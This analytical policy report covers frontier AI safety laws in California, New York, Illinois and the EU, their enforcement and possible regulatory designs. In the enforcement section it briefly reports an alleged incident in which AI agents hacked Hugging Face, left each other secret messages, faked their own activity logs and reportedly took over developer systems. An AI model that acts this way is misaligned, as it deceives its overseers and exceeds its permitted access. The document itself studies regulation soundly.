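The first three categories cover only incidents that have already caused harm. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories this way, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

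The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued that late amendments excluded many of the people the clause was supposed to help, such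 as contractors. A product engineer who learned that a colleague had skipped a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. This gap is serious because insiders may be the only people who know that a company has departed from its plan.

Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The bill originally allowed $10 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 percent, so a single penalty would matter mainly for bad publicity, though penalties for many violations could add up.

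### What New York and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer, unanimously in its House and almost unanimously in its Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

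| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who runs it | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
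| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Higher for repeat violations |

New York's main additions are a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and an office dedicated to overseeing developers. Its legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but that clause was dropped in negotiations with heavy industry involvement, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit clause despite fierce opposition from technology lobbyists, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that opposition.

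The Illinois auditor will check whether a company complied with the law and its own framework. This addresses one weakness of California's law, which doesn't require anyone to check compliance, but the auditor won't judge whether the framework itself is good. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set, with transparency from California, an oversight office from New York and audits from Illinois. Starting in 2028, a company that does business in all three states will face all of these duties.

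### The enforcement record

California had announced no penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026, 11 months after the law took effect. The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page provides a confidential portal for reports, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The state's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, according to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm.

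The first public accusation came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law, but it has not announced a case over the release.

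The dispute shows how much depends on the company's drafting. OpenAI wrote the sentence and was the first to interpret it. A court could read it differently, but would have no outside standard to compare it with.

OpenAI's July 2026 breakout was a bigger test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth category, which concerns deception, could have applied. It arguably could have, because the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. They did this during a cybersecurity test, which was not obviously "designed to elicit" deception. The harder condition is that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.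 The developer is the first to judge whether it does, because it decides whether to file a report.

The law also failed to catch similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and another involving OpenAI agents and a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When he sued in November, the caption of the complaint cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Yet he alleges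 in the complaint that OpenAI failed "to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 was written to punish.

The older laws may be more useful than SB 53. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order a company to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides for a fine. California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 in its case.

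OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked for a stronger law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but it would not clearly cover agents taking over the developer's own systems, which the state alleges also happened at OpenAI.

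In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one law creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety and another setting standards for AI auditors. Later that month he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, which would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down.

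The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all developers. Independent organisations would test models during training as well as before release, companies would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These changes would move California from enforcing companies' plans to setting its own minimum. Most of the proposals would need the Legislature to act, and they will also depend on Newsom's successor, because he leaves office in January 2027.

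### The European route

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives regulators more power over the same companies. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

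The duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the details until formal standards exist. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way and can expect more questions.

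Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

The safety chapter uses the same mechanism as SB 53. Each company writes a framework, defines the levels of risk it will accept, and sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office. It also sends a report on each new model by the time the model reaches the market. In some ways the code is stricter than SB 53. The AI Office receives unredacted documents, and companies generally have to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already on the market.

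The EU's incident reporting rules have a problem similar to California's. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on AI systems and real-world harm, so a frontier model could cause a purely digital incident that nobody has to report. The Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents, and the code contains similar wording. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignored them would be taking a risk because the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules. A bank that dismissed its examiner's guidance as non-binding would face much the same risk.

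The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's penalty for a single violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

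### Europe's late standards

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, didn't start on time. Like the rules for machinery, they leave the technical detail to private standards bodies. The Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline, partly because the drafters had to agree on how to measure qualities such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight for very different products.

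Most of the duties were due to apply from August 2026, and without standards, companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council agreed to one in 2026. The duties moved to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay weakens the case for solving the pacing problem by leaving the details to a standards body. The EU passed its law, then had to postpone a large part of it because the technical work took longer than the political negotiations. The duties for general-purpose AI started on schedule because the Act had provided a quicker substitute, the code of practice. The code was quicker because it was based on companies describing their own methods, which is much easier than agreeing on a test that every company must pass.

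### Vague plans and weakened plans

Like deception law, these laws reward vague promises. If one developer writes that it will not release a model if novices who use it do better than a control group at planning a biological attack, and another writes that it will "assess biological risks using appropriate methods", the first is more likely to break its plan because its promise is much more specific, even though it is the more careful company.

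Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A large developer can also change its plan, but if the change is material, the law requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This appears to let a company weaken its plan, release a model the next day and publish its reasons a month later. OpenAI might not need to change its plan at all, because it could invoke the existing clause about rivals' high-risk systems and argue that it had modified nothing.

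Companies have changed their safety policies since SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to holding back models too dangerous for its safeguards. The new version dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. Anthropic would delay development only if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the field to less careful ones. It also promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

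The change did not clearly involve SB 53, because Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to satisfy the law. Anthropic described the scaling policy as voluntary, so its best-known safety promise was not in the document that California can enforce. The law's ban on misleading statements would still apply if Anthropic misdescribed how it manages catastrophic risk, but it doesn't stop the company from openly changing its policy.

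OpenAI seems to be moving the other way. According to Constantin, it began rewriting its safety rules in response to the breakout.

Supporters of these laws reply that publicity and outside checks limit the damage. A company that weakens its plan has to do so publicly and give reasons, and journalists, customers and legislators can compare the new plan with the old one. That is better than a private change of policy. However, Anthropic kept its change despite plenty of criticism, which suggests that publicity mainly informs people rather than stopping companies from weakening their plans.

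Outside checks could do more, but so far they have depended on the company's consent. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to examining 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Illinois's auditors will have a legal basis for their work, but an audit against a vague plan will be easy to pass.

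The FDA avoids most of this trouble with its change plans for medical AI because it must authorise each one. SB 53 doesn't require approval, so the state can't send back a weak framework. An agency that approved frameworks would need staff who can judge them, and its reviews could delay releases. Baseline standards like those California now proposes would be a compromise, because companies could still write their own plans but would have to meet a minimum.

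### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into writing its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI.

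An executive order can't cancel a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example because it unduly burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. The argument that it conflicts with a federal statute is weak because there is no federal statute on frontier AI. Congress could override state laws directly, which lawyers call pre-emption.

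Companies have since shifted towards accepting federal rules in exchange for limits on state ones. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the plan, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. Carmakers sought the same kind of trade for self-driving cars in 2017.

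Companies reasonably argue that conflicting rules are expensive. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enacted laws. But most of those concern other subjects, and the frontier laws are so similar that a developer can largely reuse the same framework in all three states. SB 53 can also reduce duplication, because it lets California's emergency services office designate an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that follows the federal version then satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty.

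A federal copy of the state laws would extend their protection to people in every state, and a federal agency could probably check companies better than three state offices. The drawback would come later, when the rules needed updating. States passed SB 53 and its successors within about ten months of each other, and California proposed tougher rules four months after the hack. If Congress had pre-empted the state laws with the 2025 text, only Congress could have fixed the reporting threshold that didn't cover the hack.

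## Rules written to be revised: designs, evidence and objections

California's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and widening it requires a new bill. A legislature or agency can avoid this problem by including a way to revise the rule in its original text, such as an expiry date or a power for an agency to change a number in it. Lawyers disagree about whether an agency should write even this kind of rule while an industry is still changing fast.

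### Whether to warn or to bind

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that an agency facing a new industry often does better to threaten than to write rules. By threats he means warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials say what may happen if firms behave in a certain way. An early rule puts a poor understanding of the facts into law for years and invites lawsuits, while doing nothing leaves the public without a say as the industry takes shape. Wu thinks threats are much harder to justify once an industry has settled.

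His main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the right to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the case. The episode lasted about a year and involved no rulemaking.

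In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) points out that Madison River never admitted wrongdoing or even conceded that the FCC had authority over the matter. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no such authority over Comcast. Brito also argues that Wu presents a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, start a rulemaking and later drop it, or use emergency procedures. But an inquiry doesn't stop the conduct while it runs, and courts fully or partly blocked five of OSHA's nine emergency standards.

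Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, worries instead that threats become outdated. In the late 1980s the FDA drafted a policy on which computer programs it would regulate as medical devices. It never finished the policy and withdrew it in 2005, after computers had transformed medicine. Cortez argues that this kind of inertia usually lasts until a disaster. In his view, an agency may start with threats but should soon follow them with binding law. If it fears acting too early, it can adjust the timing of a rule, most simply by giving it an expiry date.

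NHTSA's ten years of self-driving guidance without a performance standard fit Cortez's diagnosis well, but the evidence for his remedy is weaker. He praised the FCC for turning its threats into binding rules, but a court struck down most of those rules in 2014. The FCC wrote stricter ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. Another court struck down the restored rules in January 2025, relying on *Loper Bright*. The FCC's problem was an unclear statute, which an agency can't fix by issuing threats or adding expiry dates to its rules.

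Officials' threats to companies also tend to be private. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, accepts that such threats often work, but argues that outsiders can't tell persuasion from coercion without seeing what officials said. He proposes making routine contacts between officials and companies more transparent. The federal review of AI models has the same weakness, because the administration won't disclose how the review works.

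### Duties to plan

A binding rule can avoid specifying technical details by requiring firms to plan how they will serve a public goal and letting them choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gave this design its name. States have applied it to factories since the 1980s, and California's SB 53 is a recent example.

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, after residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. Industry feared chemical bans and negotiated this law instead. A firm must trace toxic chemicals through its plant, write a plan for using less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006) report in *Management-Based Strategies* that the firm does not have to carry out the plan, and they count 14 states with similar laws. SB 53 is stricter on this point,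 because a developer must comply with its own framework.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring pollution-prevention plans. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, but the difference had disappeared about six years after a law passed. Plants probably found the cheap reductions, such as reusing a solvent, in their first plan and had fewer left to find later. Managers may also have lost interest and copied the previous year's plan.

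Other estimates are smaller. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes lowered annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. An earlier paper on the same programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found an average reduction of about 12 percent, with 24 percent in states that acted early and 5 percent in those that acted late. The late states may have copied the text without committing to enforce it, which is also a risk for states that copy California now. All these figures rely on plants' own reports.

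Even 12 percent is much better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care code achieved, which also asked firms to plan but had no law behind it. Coglianese and Nash's book likewise found weaker results where governments or trade groups only encouraged planning. However, the toxics studies measured pollution that plants release every year, and nobody can yet count the catastrophes avoided by AI safety frameworks.

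Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for using this design on AI because a fixed rule may miss its target. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, doesn't stop a model from inferring race from postcodes. A duty to look for discrimination and correct it would apply whether the model uses race directly or infers it. They would make the duty stricter for riskier systems and for firms with bad records, with the strictest version requiring a regulator to approve the plan. They would also keep specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis-line details to someone who asks about self-harm.

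Coglianese and Crum use the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not work out what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is speculation, and it assumes a reviewer with the skill to spot the gap and the power to insist on the testing. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) makes the choice of design depend partly on the regulator's capacity. A duty to plan requires a lot of capacity, because inspectors have to judge a different document at every firm.

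### Expiry dates, reviews and deadlines

In *The Innovation State*, Ranchordás (2015) recommends that regulators control when a rule applies. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A sunrise clause delays the start so that firms can design for the rule before it binds them. Illinois has done this with its 2028 audits. An experimental regulation lets the government try a rule before committing to it.

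A sunset clause can also end a rule that nearly everyone wants to keep. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants, about 3,200 by the end, to assess how terrorists might attack them and to follow a department-approved security plan. Congress had authorised the scheme only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and on 28 July the department lost its power to enforce the plans. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

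The opposite failure is renewing rules out of habit. Congress has repeatedly extended its ban on passenger safety rules for spaceflight, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to extend its crash reporting order unchanged. An expiry date forces somebody to decide, but not to look at the evidence first. Ranchordás therefore wants regulators to test temporary rules and review them systematically, and the rules themselves would have to require this.

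A rule with scheduled reviews stays in force while the agency reconsiders it. The Energy Department must decide at least every six years whether to tighten its efficiency standard for each type of appliance. By 2020 it had missed its deadlines for more than 20 products. States and environmental groups sued, and in 2022 the department agreed to a timetable. A review date seems to work when outsiders can sue the agency for missing it. The EPA has needed the same pressure to review its air quality standards.

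Deadlines for new rules have a mixed record too. They sped up OSHA's standards, but the FAA missed the deadline for its drone proposal by many months. The consequence of missing a deadline probably matters more than the date. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste before firms buried it. If the EPA missed a deadline, any burial of the wastes it covered would become illegal. This gave waste producers a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA completed the last group on schedule in May 1990.

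### Shorter routes to a rule

An agency can save time at the start by issuing an interim final rule and taking comments afterwards. The Commerce Department did this in January 2025 with the first US export controls on the weights of advanced AI models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its scope would have narrowed as open models improved. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

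Interim rules can also last too long without scrutiny. The GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies issued between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Agencies invited comments afterwards on 77 of them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those.

Negotiated rulemaking is meant to settle disputes before an agency proposes a rule. A 1990 law lets the agency convene a committee, usually of no more than 25 people, from industry, consumer groups and the agency itself. A neutral facilitator helps them agree on a draft. The public still comments on the resulting proposal. If the committee fails to agree, the agency writes its own proposal.

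*Negotiated Rulemaking*, a commentary published by the Eno Center for Transportation, recommends the method for automated vehicles. It cites a training rule for new lorry drivers, on which a committee reached consensus in May 2015 after about three months of meetings. The final rule came nine months after the proposal, compared with just over three years for NHTSA's stability control rule for heavy vehicles. This comparison makes the method look faster than it was, because it leaves out the committee's work and the ten months between consensus and proposal. Congress had first ordered work on driver training in 1991, and the requirements did not apply until 2022. When Cary Coglianese compared the EPA's negotiated rules with its ordinary ones in 1997, he found no significant time savings and no fall in lawsuits. Negotiation may still improve a technical test, because engineers from several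 companies can point out flaws before the agency commits to it.

Changing a number in a rule is easier than rewriting the whole rule, if the law allows it. Every year since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the deal size above which companies must report a merger, which was originally $50 million and reached $126.4 million in 2025. The commission needs no public comment because Congress wrote the formula, which follows national output. No comparable official statistic exists for AI, and estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency run from threefold to sixfold, so an agency would have to use judgment to update an AI threshold. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold this way, but California's regulators cannot.

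### China's four-month rule

China showed how quickly a government can impose binding rules on AI companies when it faces few obstacles. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. It and six other agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft.

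China moved quickly partly because it could build on earlier rules. It already had laws on cybersecurity and personal data, a 2022 regulation requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms, and rules on synthetic media that had applied since January 2023. The new measures had only 24 articles and extended existing duties to a new product. Services able to influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register, as similar services already did. Technical detail followed in February 2024, when a standards committee told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90 percent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 of them were acceptable.

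The regulator also gave way on several points. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. In the final text, the regulator asked instead for effective measures to improve accuracy. It dropped a three-month limit for retraining a model that had produced banned content, a duty to verify users' real identities, and a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan. It also exempted research and services not offered to the public in China. Companies still had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that threatened the state.

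Comments evidently mattered, since Chinese scholars and companies had criticised several of the provisions that changed. But the regulator did not have to publish or answer the comments, so outsiders can't tell who won which concession. It did not have to defend a cost-benefit analysis either, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's regulation. An American agency could copy the approach of writing a short rule that builds on existing duties, much as NHTSA used an old reporting power for its crash order. Removing court review would save far more time, but court review stopped the Reagan administration from cancelling the airbag standard without a good reason.

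### Easy to change, easy to weaken

Most of these designs make it as quick to loosen a rule as to tighten it. NHTSA has relaxed its crash reporting order twice, and the Commerce Department abandoned its controls on model weights within four months. Companies follow revisions because their money depends on them, while the people a rule protects rarely know one is under way.

Congress dealt with this in the appliance programme by forbidding the Energy Department to lower any standard it had set. In 2002 the Bush administration replaced a stricter standard for air conditioners with a weaker one, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled this illegal. Such a ratchet suits efficiency standards because engineers can be fairly sure that products will keep improving. It would be dangerous for an AI rule based on a guess, because an agency that guessed wrong could not undo the rule. A ratchet on reporting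 duties would be safer, since a mistake would only create some unnecessary paperwork.

Loosening regulation doesn't always make people less safe. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to lighter regulation with types it had not. Innovation and market entry rose, and severe adverse events did not increase. They fell for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced more liability. Rogers concludes that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits had partly replaced approval before sale. The result may not carry over to frontier AI, which is not mature and has few agreed standards.

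The gains in innovation were largest among smaller, less experienced firms, which supports a common objection to frequent revision, that adapting to each new version of a rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If each yearly revision costs $200,000 in legal and engineering time, a company with $2 million in revenue spends 10 percent of it on the revision, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.0004 percent. When regulators change only the threshold, companies avoid most of this work, and a revenue floor like California's $500 million exempts small developers from nearly all of it. The objection is stronger for ordinary AI products, because small firms do make those.

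### A reporting duty with its own corrections

Suppose Congress gives an agency the power to issue reporting orders and writes four provisions into the law:

1. A developer of a covered model must report within 72 hours whenever one of its models enters a computer system without permission, whoever owns the system.
2. Every January the agency publishes a new compute threshold for covered models, which takes effect 60 days later.
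3. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt.
4. The duty lapses after five years unless Congress renews it, and a year before that the agency must publish what the reports have shown.

The duty would have applied to the Hugging Face hack, because it depends on what the model did, not on whether anyone was hurt.

The 60-day limit matters more than the yearly review. If the January figure is right on the day the agency publishes it, the threshold in force is never more than 425 days old. At that age, it would be wrong by a factor of about 8 if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 4 if it improves threefold. If each update took an ordinary rulemaking of 401 days, the threshold could be 766 days old, and wrong by a factor of about 43 at the sixfold rate or 10 at the threefold rate.

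| Cause of delay | What the design does about it |
|---|---|
| Proving costs and feasibility | Avoids most of it, because reports are cheap; NHTSA's crash order costs the industry about $2.4 million a year |
| Comments before the duty starts | Avoids them if the statute allows orders, as NHTSA's does |
| Lawsuits | Leaves less to attack, though a developer could challenge each new threshold as arbitrary |
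| White House review | Still needs paperwork clearance, which lasts at most three years |
| Missing expertise | Still needs staff who can set the threshold and understand the reports |
| Political reluctance | Adds a risk, because opponents can end the duty by doing nothing |
| Passing the statute | No help; Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law |

The expiry date is the weakest provision. Expiry dates suit restrictions that rest on thin evidence, but a reporting duty supplies evidence. A government that disliked the reports could also let the duty lapse, as the chemical security scheme did by accident. Congress could instead make the duty permanent and attach a consequence to the yearly review. If the agency missed its January date, the threshold would automatically fall to a third of its previous level, in line with the lower estimate of efficiency gains. Developers just below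 the threshold would then press for a timely review, as the waste producers did in the 1980s.
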